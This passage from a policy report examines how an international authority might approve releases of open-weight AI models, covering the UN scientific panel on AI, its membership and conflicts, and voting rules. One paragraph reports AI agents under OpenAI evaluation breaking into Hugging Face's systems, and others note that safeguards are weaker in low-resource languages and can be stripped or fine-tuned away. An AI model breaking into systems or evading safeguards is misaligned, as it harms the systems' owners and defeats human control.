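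Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. The reviewers first assessed everyone's expertise. The UN then chose 40 people, taking into account their disciplines, regions and gender, and how technologically developed their countries were. With so many applicants, it could improve the balance without accepting weak candidates.

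The same three bodies now staff the panel's secretariat, which the digital technologies office coordinates. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN cannot review or approve the panel's findings. Even so, a release authority should keep its secretariat separate from the selection of its assessors, because an assessor hoping for a second term might hesitate to disagree with an office that would help decide whether to reappoint them.

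Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The list contained 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

### The vote in the General Assembly

Governments had created the panel by consensus, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

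The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, the US government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The UN's account of the meeting does not include Paraguay's reasons.

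The panel has no authority, so the complaint about authority is weak. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the resolution did not require the reviewers to explain why they preferred one applicant to another, although the UN published its criteria and the names of the people it chose. A release authority could publish a short statement of reasons for each appointment, which would take little effort and help rejected candidates and their governments accept the outcome.

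Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, because of his links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly had to accept or reject the list as a whole.

Voting on a whole list protects its balance. If governments could strike out names one at a time, a majority might remove the Israeli or the Iranian member for reasons unrelated to AI. A release authority should also hold a single vote on the whole list. Before that vote, any state should be able to challenge a candidate before an independent committee, but only over qualifications or a conflict of interest.

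Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote and repeated the bloc's call for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. These countries have a large majority in the Assembly, so the American objection could not stop the appointments. If they outvoted the United States on the choice of assessors for a release authority, however, the US government would have an excuse to ignore the assessors' findings. The list of assessors should therefore need separate majorities from the frontier states and the developing countries, as the council's independent members do.

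### Counting the members by region and workplace

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. Anyone can use it to check the panel's regional balance, starting by placing each member's country in its regional group for UN elections. Türkiye and Israel, for example, are both in the Western European and Others group.

| UN regional group | Nationalities on the panel | Panel members | UN member states | States per panel member |
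|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda | 8 | 54 | 6.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 10 | 54 | 5.4 |
| Eastern Europe | Latvia, Poland, Russia | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 4 | 33 | 8.3 |
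| Western Europe and Others | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |

The Western group has 15% of the UN's members but 38% of the panel. Africa has a fifth of the panel, which is less than its share of UN members but about twice its share of the IPCC's current authors.

Twenty-one of the 40 members are from countries that UNCTAD classifies as developing. They are all the members from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, everyone in the Asia-Pacific group except the Japanese and South Korean members, and the Turkish member. Their share, 53%, is close to the IPCC's 51%. Without the two Chinese members, the Emirati and the Singaporean, the number falls to 17.

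The last step is to note the country of each institution where a member has a post, including any organisation the member founded. If the biography names posts in both a developing and a developed country, the member goes under "both". If the country is not clear from the biography, the member goes under "unclear".

| Nationality | Works in a developing country | Works in a developed country | Both | Unclear | Total |
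|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing country | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Developed country | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 10 | 23 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

The five who work in developed countries are from Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. The two under "both" are Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and teaches at Columbia University, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso and is a professor in Luxembourg. The unclear cases are the members from Cabo Verde, Mexico and Pakistan, one of the two from China, and a German at Meta. The Mexican and the Chinese member probably work in their home countries. Assuming the German works in a developed country, between 10 and 16 of the 40 members work in developing countries, well below the 21 counted by nationality.

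The difference is clearest for Africa. Only three of the region's eight members definitely work there: Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

The limit of two members per nationality did not prevent this concentration. The panel has two Americans, but at least seven members work in the United States. Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the rules allow from one institution.

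A release authority would do better to guarantee a minimum number of places for assessors who work in developing countries than to cap the number who work in any one country. A cap might exclude a useful assessor, such as a Senegalese scientist at Princeton.

### The panel's first year

The panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its co-chairs, according to the South Centre, a think tank for developing countries. Its members met in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report took four months, compared with years for an IPCC assessment, because the panel was summarising existing research and did not need governments to approve the text.

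The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also found that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Open weights are an extreme case because nobody can recall them.

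Some of the panel's findings support wider access. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the panel warned in the report that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services can lose practical control over safeguards and over how well the technology suits local needs. In a November brief, the panel advised that countries can benefit from AI without frontier models of their own. They can adapt open-weight models at modest cost with rented computing power and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A government that wanted a release approved could cite this brief, though it concerns open models in general and does not show that any particular one is safe.

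People can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's November *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, and tests written with native speakers also let a country check how a model performs in its own language. These weaker protections matter more for a clinic or school that uses the model as published than for determined criminals, who can strip the safeguards from open weights in any language. Assessors who work in English may never notice the problem.

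In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September while world leaders were gathering in New York. The panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It released the brief before editing was complete. Oweke points out that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, which is reasonable for a warning but unwise for an irreversible decision.

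Barbados and the UN planned a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November. The organisers expected some panel members to attend, along with ministers, company leaders and the heads of AI safety institutes. The discussion was to include Guterres's proposal for a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, but no negotiated text was planned. Before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). With so few teams, low-income countries would have the most trouble dealing with a mistaken approval, which is a good reason to give them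 a say in approvals.

The panel will present its next report to governments in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms at a review that September. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings, but if they dislike them, they can change or end its mandate.

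### Independence and conflicts of interest

Oweke sees a tension between political acceptance and scientific credibility. Governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs, while scientists need freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. The IPCC has separate stages for governments and for experts, which is partly why it is slow. The AI panel is faster and more independent, but governments took no part in drafting its reports and so have less reason to support them. A release authority can manage this tension more easily than a purely advisory panel, because governments would have influence through the council's vote and would not need to shape the assessment.

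Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. According to their biographies, they are Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Their knowledge of the industry is useful for a general report, but on a release authority at least some of them would be judging models made by their employer or its competitors.

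In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. The article appeared four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI's agents. That brief was hardly favourable to the company, so the ties had not produced an obvious bias, but they could still give a government that lost a vote grounds to dismiss the panel's assessment.

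The panel's rules on such ties are incomplete. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not specify which interests disqualify someone or when a member must withdraw from a discussion, as Gavi's policy does. It also leaves open how the panel should write its own procedures. In February, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The July report did not make clear how the panel settles the text when members do not reach consensus, or how it manages their interests, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's funders, but not the amounts they gave.

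A release authority should publish its assessors' interests and have an ethics officer decide who may work on each application. Employees of frontier developers should not serve as assessors. Excluding everyone who has received a grant from an AI company's investor would go too far, because a few donors fund much of the research on AI risks. Grant recipients could assess any application except those from that company or its direct competitors.

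### What advising on a release would require

The panel's mandate would have to change first. It can only analyse existing research, and hardly any independent research exists on a model that nobody outside the company has used. The panel already faced this difficulty in its preliminary report, according to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin. The panel based its account of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, on two pages by Anthropic and one by a participant in the company's security programme. The post accuses the panel of repeating marketing, but the panel has few other sources because it cannot run its own tests.

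Assessors would therefore need enough control over the unpublished model to train away its refusals. The authority could install the weights on isolated computers it controlled, or the developer could keep them and let assessors fine-tune a copy under supervision. Either way, the authority would have to employ engineers, since the panel has no laboratory and its members have other jobs.

It would also need different specialists. The panel includes a philosopher, a journalist and an expert on children's rights, who are well suited to a broad report on AI and society. None of the 40 biographies mentions biological weapons, and only one, that of the Israeli professor Lior Rokach, mentions cybersecurity. The restriction to civilian AI would have to end, because armies can download open weights too. The assessors could still avoid recommending a decision by reporting only whether the model had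 crossed danger thresholds that the council had set in advance. The council would then vote on the release.

Experts whose work has so far been for publication would have to keep confidential both trade secrets and descriptions of how a model could help someone carry out an attack. American officials would be unlikely to let an employee of a Russian state bank examine an American company's weights, and China might object to some Americans. But if each government could veto assessors, it could pick the team that judged its own companies. The authority should apply the same security check to everyone, conduct the tests at its own sites and give assessors only the material they need.

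The work would also have to be much faster. The panel's first brief appeared within about three months of the incident it covered, and its preliminary report took four months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups publish special reports on urgent topics, but a release decision would need a team that was ready when the application arrived.

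Assessing applications would take too much time to do unpaid. If the authority received 20 applications a year and each needed ten assessors for two full weeks, the work would total 400 weeks, or ten weeks a year for each of 40 assessors. The authority should pay the assessors' employers as well as the assessors, so that a university in Kampala, for example, could hire someone to teach in their absence. Otherwise, those able to accept would mostly be people at rich institutions, and the places for developing countries would go to their citizens abroad or stay empty.

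## One release decision under different voting rules

The same votes on a council can release a model or keep it private, depending on how the treaty counts them and what happens when neither side has enough. In a hypothetical case, a developer in one of six frontier states applies to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Only two countries are clearly frontier states today, so the example assumes that the industry has spread. The treaty counts 15 of the council's 30 members as developing countries and groups China with the frontier states. All 30 governments vote.

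| Group | For release | Against | Each state's share under weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 frontier states | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| 9 other high-income states | 3 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 15 developing countries | 12 | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 17 | 13 | |

The last column applies only if the treaty weights votes by computing capacity. The assumed shares are 60% of the votes for the frontier states, 25% for the other high-income states and 15% for the developing countries, divided equally within each group, so one frontier state has as many votes as ten developing countries. An unequal division would be more realistic, because the United States has far more than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

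### If the developer needs approval

Suppose first that the developer may publish only if the council approves. Under a simple majority, 16 votes are enough, so the council approves the release by 17 to 13. Under a two-thirds rule, approval requires 20 votes, so the council refuses the release even though most of its members want it.

A double majority like the Global Fund's also leads to a refusal. The developing countries form one group of 15, the richer states form another, and a motion needs ten votes in each. Twelve developing countries vote for the release, but only five richer states do. The result would be the same if all 15 developing countries supported it.

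With weighted votes, the two frontier supporters contribute 20%, the three other high-income supporters 8.3% and the 12 developing countries 12%. Support totals 40.3%, so the council refuses. If the three developing countries that voted against had voted in favour, support would be 43.3% and the council would still refuse. A vote in favour from one more frontier state instead would bring support to 50.3%, and the developer could publish.

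Under the Seabed Authority's procedure, the result depends on whether the technical assessors recommend the release. If they do, opponents need 20 votes to overturn the recommendation and have 13, so it stands. If they don't, supporters need 20 votes and have 17, so the model stays private.

### If the council has to prohibit the release

Now suppose the developer may publish unless the council prohibits it. The opponents, rather than the supporters, now need enough votes, even though no government has changed its mind.

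| Rule | Developer needs approval | Developer may publish unless prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (16 votes) | Release: 17 for | Release: 13 against |
| Two-thirds (20 votes) | No release: 17 for | Release: 13 against |
| Double majority (10 votes in each group) | No release: 5 richer states and 12 developing countries for | Release: 10 richer states and 3 developing countries against |
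| Weighted votes, simple majority | No release: 40.3% for | No release: 59.7% against |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds | No release: 40.3% for | Release: 59.7% against |

With equal votes, the developer can now publish under all three rules. With weighted votes, the authority prohibits the release if a simple majority is enough, but not if two-thirds is required.

These results do not change if the applicant's own government has to withdraw from the vote, assuming it was one of the two frontier supporters. But the weighted vote for a prohibition then rises to 66.3%, just short of two-thirds.

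### What a blocking minority protects

The table below covers the rules that give each state one vote. For the Seabed Authority's procedure, it treats the frontier states, the other high-income states and the developing countries as three chambers. Overturning a favourable recommendation then requires 20 votes and a majority in every chamber.

| Rule | Blocking minority | Developing countries needed to block alone | Can the frontier states block alone? |
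|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 15 | 15 | No |
| Two-thirds | 11 | 11 | No |
| Double majority | 6 from one group | 6 | Yes, if all six agree |
| Seabed procedure, against overturning a recommendation | 3 frontier states | 8 | Yes, with three |

Under the double majority, six developing countries can block a motion but cannot pass one. If releases require approval, they can keep a model private, but if releases are allowed unless prohibited, they can only ensure that the developer may publish. A government offered half the seats on a council therefore needs to know the default before it can judge what those seats would let it do.

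The default matters more as the voting rule becomes stricter. Each group of 15 can cast anywhere from 0 to 15 votes for release, so there are 256 possible divisions of the vote. Under a simple majority, the default settles only the 16 divisions in which the council ties 15–15. It settles 124 under a two-thirds rule and 184, or 72%, under the double majority. Some divisions are much more likely than others, so these figures are not probabilities. But a double majority would often leave the council unable either to approve or to prohibit a release.

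A treaty that required "two-thirds for all decisions" would leave open the most important question, which is whether two-thirds must vote to approve a release or to prohibit it. In the example, neither a motion to approve nor a motion to prohibit would reach 20 votes, so whoever worded the motion would decide the result.

### If developing countries opposed the release

Developing countries would not always need a default of release. Most of them supported this release, but they could just as easily oppose the release of a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. If only their votes were reversed, to three for release and 12 against, the council would divide 8 to 22. The model would then stay private under every rule and either default, including the Seabed Authority's procedure with a favourable recommendation. Most members of each group would oppose the release, so no group would need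 protection from the others.

The default matters again if the richer states also change sides. Four frontier states, six other high-income states and three developing countries now support the release, so the vote is 13 for and 17 against. If the developer needs approval, the double majority protects the developing countries, because approval requires ten votes from their group and only three are in favour. If the release goes ahead unless the council prohibits it, the 12 developing countries that oppose it cannot stop it, because only five richer states vote with them. Under weighted voting by simple majority, the release has 59.7% support and goes ahead under either default.

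Developing countries should therefore not choose a default by guessing how they will vote on the first few applications. They will probably want some models published and others kept private, and a treaty has to work for both.

### Choosing a default

Making release the default would change current practice the least, since developers can already publish unless a national law stops them. It would also address the fear that a few governments will use safety as an excuse to withhold technology. But if the vote deadlocked, a developer could publish weights that nobody could recall. Under a two-thirds rule, this could happen even if 19 of the 30 governments had voted to stop the release. Refusal is therefore the safer default for a highly capable model.

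If a council deadlocks over releasing a model, the fallback could be supervised access, a middle option between publication and complete secrecy that the council could still end if the model proved dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a fallback for AI chips that would enforce rules agreed by several governments. When those rules expired, the chips would revert to a stricter basic set. The paper argues that states might then accept having no veto over new rules, because they could keep the basic set instead. It doubts that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

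Temporary decisions work less well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has some changes made by a technical body lapse unless an Executive Council, whose members each have a veto, approves them. This is sensible for an urgent change to a testing standard, but a release of open weights cannot be undone after the upload.

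The World Trade Organization has one of the strongest defaults in favour of adopting rulings of any international body. Forethought's survey of voting rules notes that its arbitration rulings take effect unless all members agree to reject them, including the government that won. This rule brings trade disputes to an end. If a release authority applied the same rule to its assessors' recommendations, the applicant's government could preserve a favourable recommendation by refusing to reject it, even if every other member wanted to.

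The default could also depend on how dangerous a model is. Models below thresholds the council had set in advance could be released unless the council objected, while those above them would need its approval. The council would then have time for the difficult cases, and small developers would not have to wait for a majority of its members to agree. But the assessors' findings would determine which default applied, so votes would be worth less to countries with no say over the assessors.

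### Weighted votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crisis, is the best-known body with weighted votes. Each of its 191 members has the same number of basic votes, plus more votes in proportion to its quota, the money it commits to the Fund. Basic votes make up only about 5% of the total. Quotas depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, though the formula also counts its trade, its foreign reserves and how much its external income varies.

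The United States has 16.49% of the votes at the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan programme, need half the votes. Major decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. Japan, China and Germany can also block them by voting together, with a combined 17.5%. China, India, Russia and Brazil have a combined 13.5%, which is too little to block a major decision.

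An 85% threshold would disadvantage developing countries in the invented example too. Their 15 votes are exactly 15% of the total, so the other states could reach 85% and pass a decision without any of them, while two frontier states could block it.

A country's voting power can differ from its share of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measured voting power at the IMF with the Banzhaf index. The index considers every possible combination of members and counts how often a country's departure would turn a winning combination into a losing one. The country's score is its share of all such cases. With a threshold of 50%, the United States scores 23.26%, well above its share of the votes, while Japan and China score slightly below theirs. With a threshold of 85%, the United States, Japan, China and Germany all score 2.91%.

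When a decision needs 85%, the United States is stronger relative to Germany than the index suggests. The index treats every combination as equally likely, but in practice IMF members often agree almost unanimously. When nearly everyone else is in favour, only the United States can stop the decision by itself. Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 60% would bring power closest to vote shares. However, only about a quarter of the possible combinations could pass a motion at 58%, so the default would matter more than it does at 50%. Governments should therefore negotiate the weights and the threshold of an AI treaty together.

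A current dispute over IMF quotas shows how an American veto works. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in all quotas, the IMF (2023) announced. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them, because Congress had not passed the necessary law. A year later, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), the US Treasury was still trying to get it passed. The old quotas remain in force.

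Ranck and Smith point out in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* that the quota increase would leave vote shares and the American veto unchanged. Members agreed on the previous reform in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, largely because the US government and Congress needed five years to settle it. A release authority could face the same delay if changing its voting weights required approval from a frontier state's legislature.

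Weights can also become outdated. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it has only 6.08% of the IMF's votes. In April 2026 the IMF's Executive Board considered principles for future reforms. The IMF (2026) says that quotas, which determine votes, should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the shares of the poorest, but should not change too much in any one review. Gradual change may suit a lender, but computing capacity can shift much faster than a country's share of the world economy. A release authority with weighted votes would therefore need to recalculate the weights automatically every year or two. Otherwise, states that benefited from the old weights could block new ones.

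### Weighted voting in other bodies

Weighted voting became common after the First World War among organisations that managed trade in commodities. These organisations had narrow tasks, and each member's exports and imports were an obvious measure of its importance. The IMF and the World Bank adopted weighted voting at the end of the Second World War. Forethought reports that about a fifth of international organisations used it in the postwar period, while 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity. Developing countries campaigned against weighted votes in the 1960s and 1970s, though some continued to support them in development banks and commodity agreements.

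Intelsat, which set up the global satellite communications network in 1964, based votes on members' use of the system. The first agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes. But without unanimity, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. For a few of these decisions, including those on the budget and satellite launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, and the United States could get that much without Europe.

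A threshold that falls over time stops a minority from blocking a decision indefinitely. It would be dangerous for a first ruling on open weights, because supporters of a release could wait for the threshold to fall. It could be useful when the council reviews an earlier refusal. If comparable models had been public for a year without serious harm, the council might need fewer votes to approve the release than it did the first time.

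The voting system at MIGA, the World Bank's insurance agency, is a compromise that is more generous to developing countries. Votes depend partly on shareholdings, but extra "parity votes" give developed and developing countries equal totals. In the invented example, each group of 15 would have half the votes, while frontier states would still have more than other rich states. Support for the release would rise from 40.3% to 56.7%, enough for the council to approve it by a simple majority but not by two-thirds.

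Some researchers want the IMF to require both a majority of its members and a majority of its weighted votes, according to Petróczy's review of earlier work. In the example, the release has the support of 17 states but only 40.3% of the weighted votes. Under this rule, neither approval nor prohibition would pass, so the default would again decide the case.

### Whether frontier states would join without extra votes

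The main argument for weighted voting is that powerful states will not join a binding body in which weaker ones can outvote them. Forethought's survey gives this some historical support. Powerful countries accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly but made sure that most of its resolutions would not bind them. Western governments also accepted equal votes in the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, which was mainly a forum for negotiation and easy to leave. A release authority could not offer them non-binding decisions or an easy exit, because its refusals would have to be binding and a member that could easily leave could publish a model it had refused.

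Intelsat is the more encouraging precedent. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control for the prestige of an international one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recommends Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States would have 52% of the votes in a jointly owned project. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

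That proposal divides votes according to investment, which is easier to justify when members are building something together. Members of a release authority would be asking each other not to publish models, without owning them, and a country's computing capacity is a poor indicator of how much a release would harm it.

Giving frontier states extra votes as a group may not reassure each of them either. In the example, the two frontier states that supported the release have 20% of the weighted votes but still lose because four others voted against them. If the applicant was based in one of those two states, weighted voting would have given that state no more reason to enforce the refusal. To be sure of never losing, a state would need a majority of the votes itself, which would reduce the council to an advisory role for that state.

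The counterargument is that other countries have little reason to comply with decisions they could not influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any effect on the decisions. Forethought's survey also lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting, but it bases this on theory rather than a comparison of how often states comply. An older study it cites found that organisations with weighted votes were often efficient and reached a high degree of consensus. However, those organisations had well-defined tasks and objective criteria, which a council weighing the benefits of an open model against the risk of an attack would lack.

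Developing countries remain in the IMF despite their small share of the votes, but they can borrow from it, whereas a release authority would mostly ask them for restraint. Those that felt excluded could also turn to another organisation. China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, partly because it was dissatisfied with its share at the IMF and World Bank. It has already founded an AI organisation that gives every member an equal vote.

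Developing countries gain little leverage by threatening not to comply while frontier states can enforce most of the authority's refusals on their own. But once more countries had capable developers, a treaty that allocated votes by today's computing capacity would depend on the compliance of governments that had been outvoted for years.

The terms on which a frontier state would join also depend on the default. If publication requires approval, a government that mainly fears other countries' releases needs only the power to block. A double majority with equal votes gives it that power, as long as it can find enough allies in its group. A government that wants its own companies to publish has more to lose, since blocking cannot produce an approval. It will ask either for extra votes or for release to be the default. The United States would probably be closer to the first position and China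 to the second, though a change of policy in either country could reverse this.

Equal votes in two groups are the better offer, because neither group could impose a release on the other. The frontier states would have less protection than the United States has through its veto at the IMF, but the United States has served on the IAEA's Board since 1957 with one vote and a designated seat. If funding became an obstacle, the authority could weight votes on its budget by contributions and keep votes on releases equal.

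## Whether wider representation costs technical competence

Every council seat that goes to a developing country could have gone to a country better able to judge a frontier model. A release authority can hardly afford that sacrifice, the argument runs, because a single mistaken approval is permanent. Developing countries might even be safer without a vote on a competent council than with a vote on a weak one. ("Developing" again follows UNCTAD's list, except where a study uses its own grouping.)

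The necessary skills are scarce. Okolo and Raji report that companies produced 55% of notable AI models and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. They also cite an estimate that 42% of top AI talent moves abroad. Companies also hold the unpublished weights, so even a strong university cannot study a model unless its developer agrees. Few people in poorer countries have tested AI systems of any kind. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 published external audits of AI systems in use across Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific over a decade.

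A simple calculation shows how adding members without technical expertise could make a council's rulings less accurate. Suppose nine members each have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a model gives an attacker dangerous help, and they judge independently. Their majority will be right 98% of the time. If ten members who can only guess join them, the majority of the 19 will be right 91% of the time, so mistakes will be more than four times as common.

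But council members would not judge independently, because most would rely on the same file. The quality of the ruling therefore depends less on who votes than on who produces the evidence. If the file wrongly described a model as harmless, a council of nine would probably make the same mistake as a council of 19. If it was accurate and clear, a diplomat from Lesotho could follow it as well as one from Germany.

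### Who controls the evidence

A treaty could make technical competence a condition for a seat, as the IAEA does in principle with its designated seats. Members would then have their own testing institutes and could check one another's claims. However, those institutes and the developers that gave them access would control the evidence. The states that run the institutes would also vote, and some would be home to the developers seeking approval. A strict condition would also exclude most developing countries.

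Alternatively, the authority could leave technical assessment to a separate body, like the Seabed Authority's commission or the Global Fund's review panel. That body would choose the tests and write the file on each model, so it would control what council members saw. Giving Zambia a seat on the council would not change the tests or the file. But the council might approve whatever the technical body recommended, and governments without frontier developers would then have little influence unless they helped to appoint the technical body's members.

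Independent council members, like those at Gavi, could challenge a weak argument in debate, and other members might trust them more than they would trust a rival government. But part-time members cannot test a model. They would see only the evidence that the secretariat or the developer chose to put in their file.

A separate organ of technical assessors protects competence best, because its members' qualifications do not depend on who sits on the council. Some conflict remains, since governments will want regional balance among the assessors too. The UN could choose its AI panel from a large pool, but far fewer people know how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. A region might have no qualified candidate available. The authority should then keep its standard, fill the place temporarily from elsewhere, and help the region train someone.

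### What explains how well international bodies perform

If wide representation made international bodies less competent, those with more members should perform worse. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, tested this along with several other explanations for performance. He compared 54 institutions using six sets of ratings from donor governments and a network of donors, covering areas such as results and financial management. He also surveyed the institutions' officials to measure how free they were in practice from interference by member states.

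That freedom was the best predictor of performance. An increase of one standard deviation in it was associated with a rise in the average rating from the median to the 74th percentile. The same increase in the freedom set out in an institution's formal rules was associated with a rise to only the 52nd percentile. The number of member states had almost no relationship with the average rating. Larger institutions scored lower in three of the six separate sets of ratings, but only one of those results was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

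Wide membership may still do some harm indirectly. Institutions whose members voted less alike at the UN tended to score lower, although the evidence for this was weaker, and institutions with members from more regions had less freedom in practice. But a release authority would have to include the United States and China, and their disagreements would probably cause more trouble than giving a seat to a country such as Kenya.

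*Beyond Institutional Design*, an earlier article by Lall, compares two UN food agencies, each with about 4,000 staff. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization gives its officials wide powers, but governments took over much of their work and decided almost everything by consensus. Officials at the World Food Programme kept control of its plans and budget. In British and Australian ratings of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme came eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization fifth from the bottom. Both agencies represented almost every country, so representation cannot explain the difference.

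Lall counts majority voting as a source of an organisation's freedom and consensus as a threat to it, because under consensus any state can block a decision. On this view, a veto for a frontier state could reduce the authority's freedom more than several extra seats for developing countries would. Lall also found that organisations doing more technically complex work had more freedom, which is encouraging for the people who would test models. But in a later book, he found less freedom at institutions that monitor whether states comply with rules, because governments can easily watch that work. A release authority would have the same problem, since its rulings would be highly visible.

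This research is a limited guide to an AI release authority because most of the institutions work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. Lall also counted all their members, whereas a release authority's founders would be arguing about seats on a small council. Finally, the ratings measure how well an organisation does its job overall, and a well-run organisation can still misjudge a technical question.

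### What makes people accept an international body

A competent ruling achieves little if governments ignore it, and public opinion affects how easily a government can comply. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some participants read a favourable statement about the UN or the IMF, for example that the UN holds its meetings on military conflicts in public, while others read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

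| Quality in the statement | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decision-making | 0.256 |

All six qualities increased confidence, so people cared about both how an organisation works and what it achieves. An equal say, the quality closest to a fair share of votes, had the smallest effect, so wider representation might do less than the other qualities to make a release authority popular. However, this ranking is less certain than the finding that every statement helped, because the researchers compared each group with people who had read nothing, not with the other groups.

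The results also varied by policy area. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a clear effect. For the UN's work on security, only the two democratic qualities did, and for its work on climate change none did. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of bodies with greater authority, which would apply to a council that could forbid a release. They classed efficiency as a "technocratic" quality but did not test expertise, so the experiment cannot show whether expert advice would make people more willing to accept a ruling.

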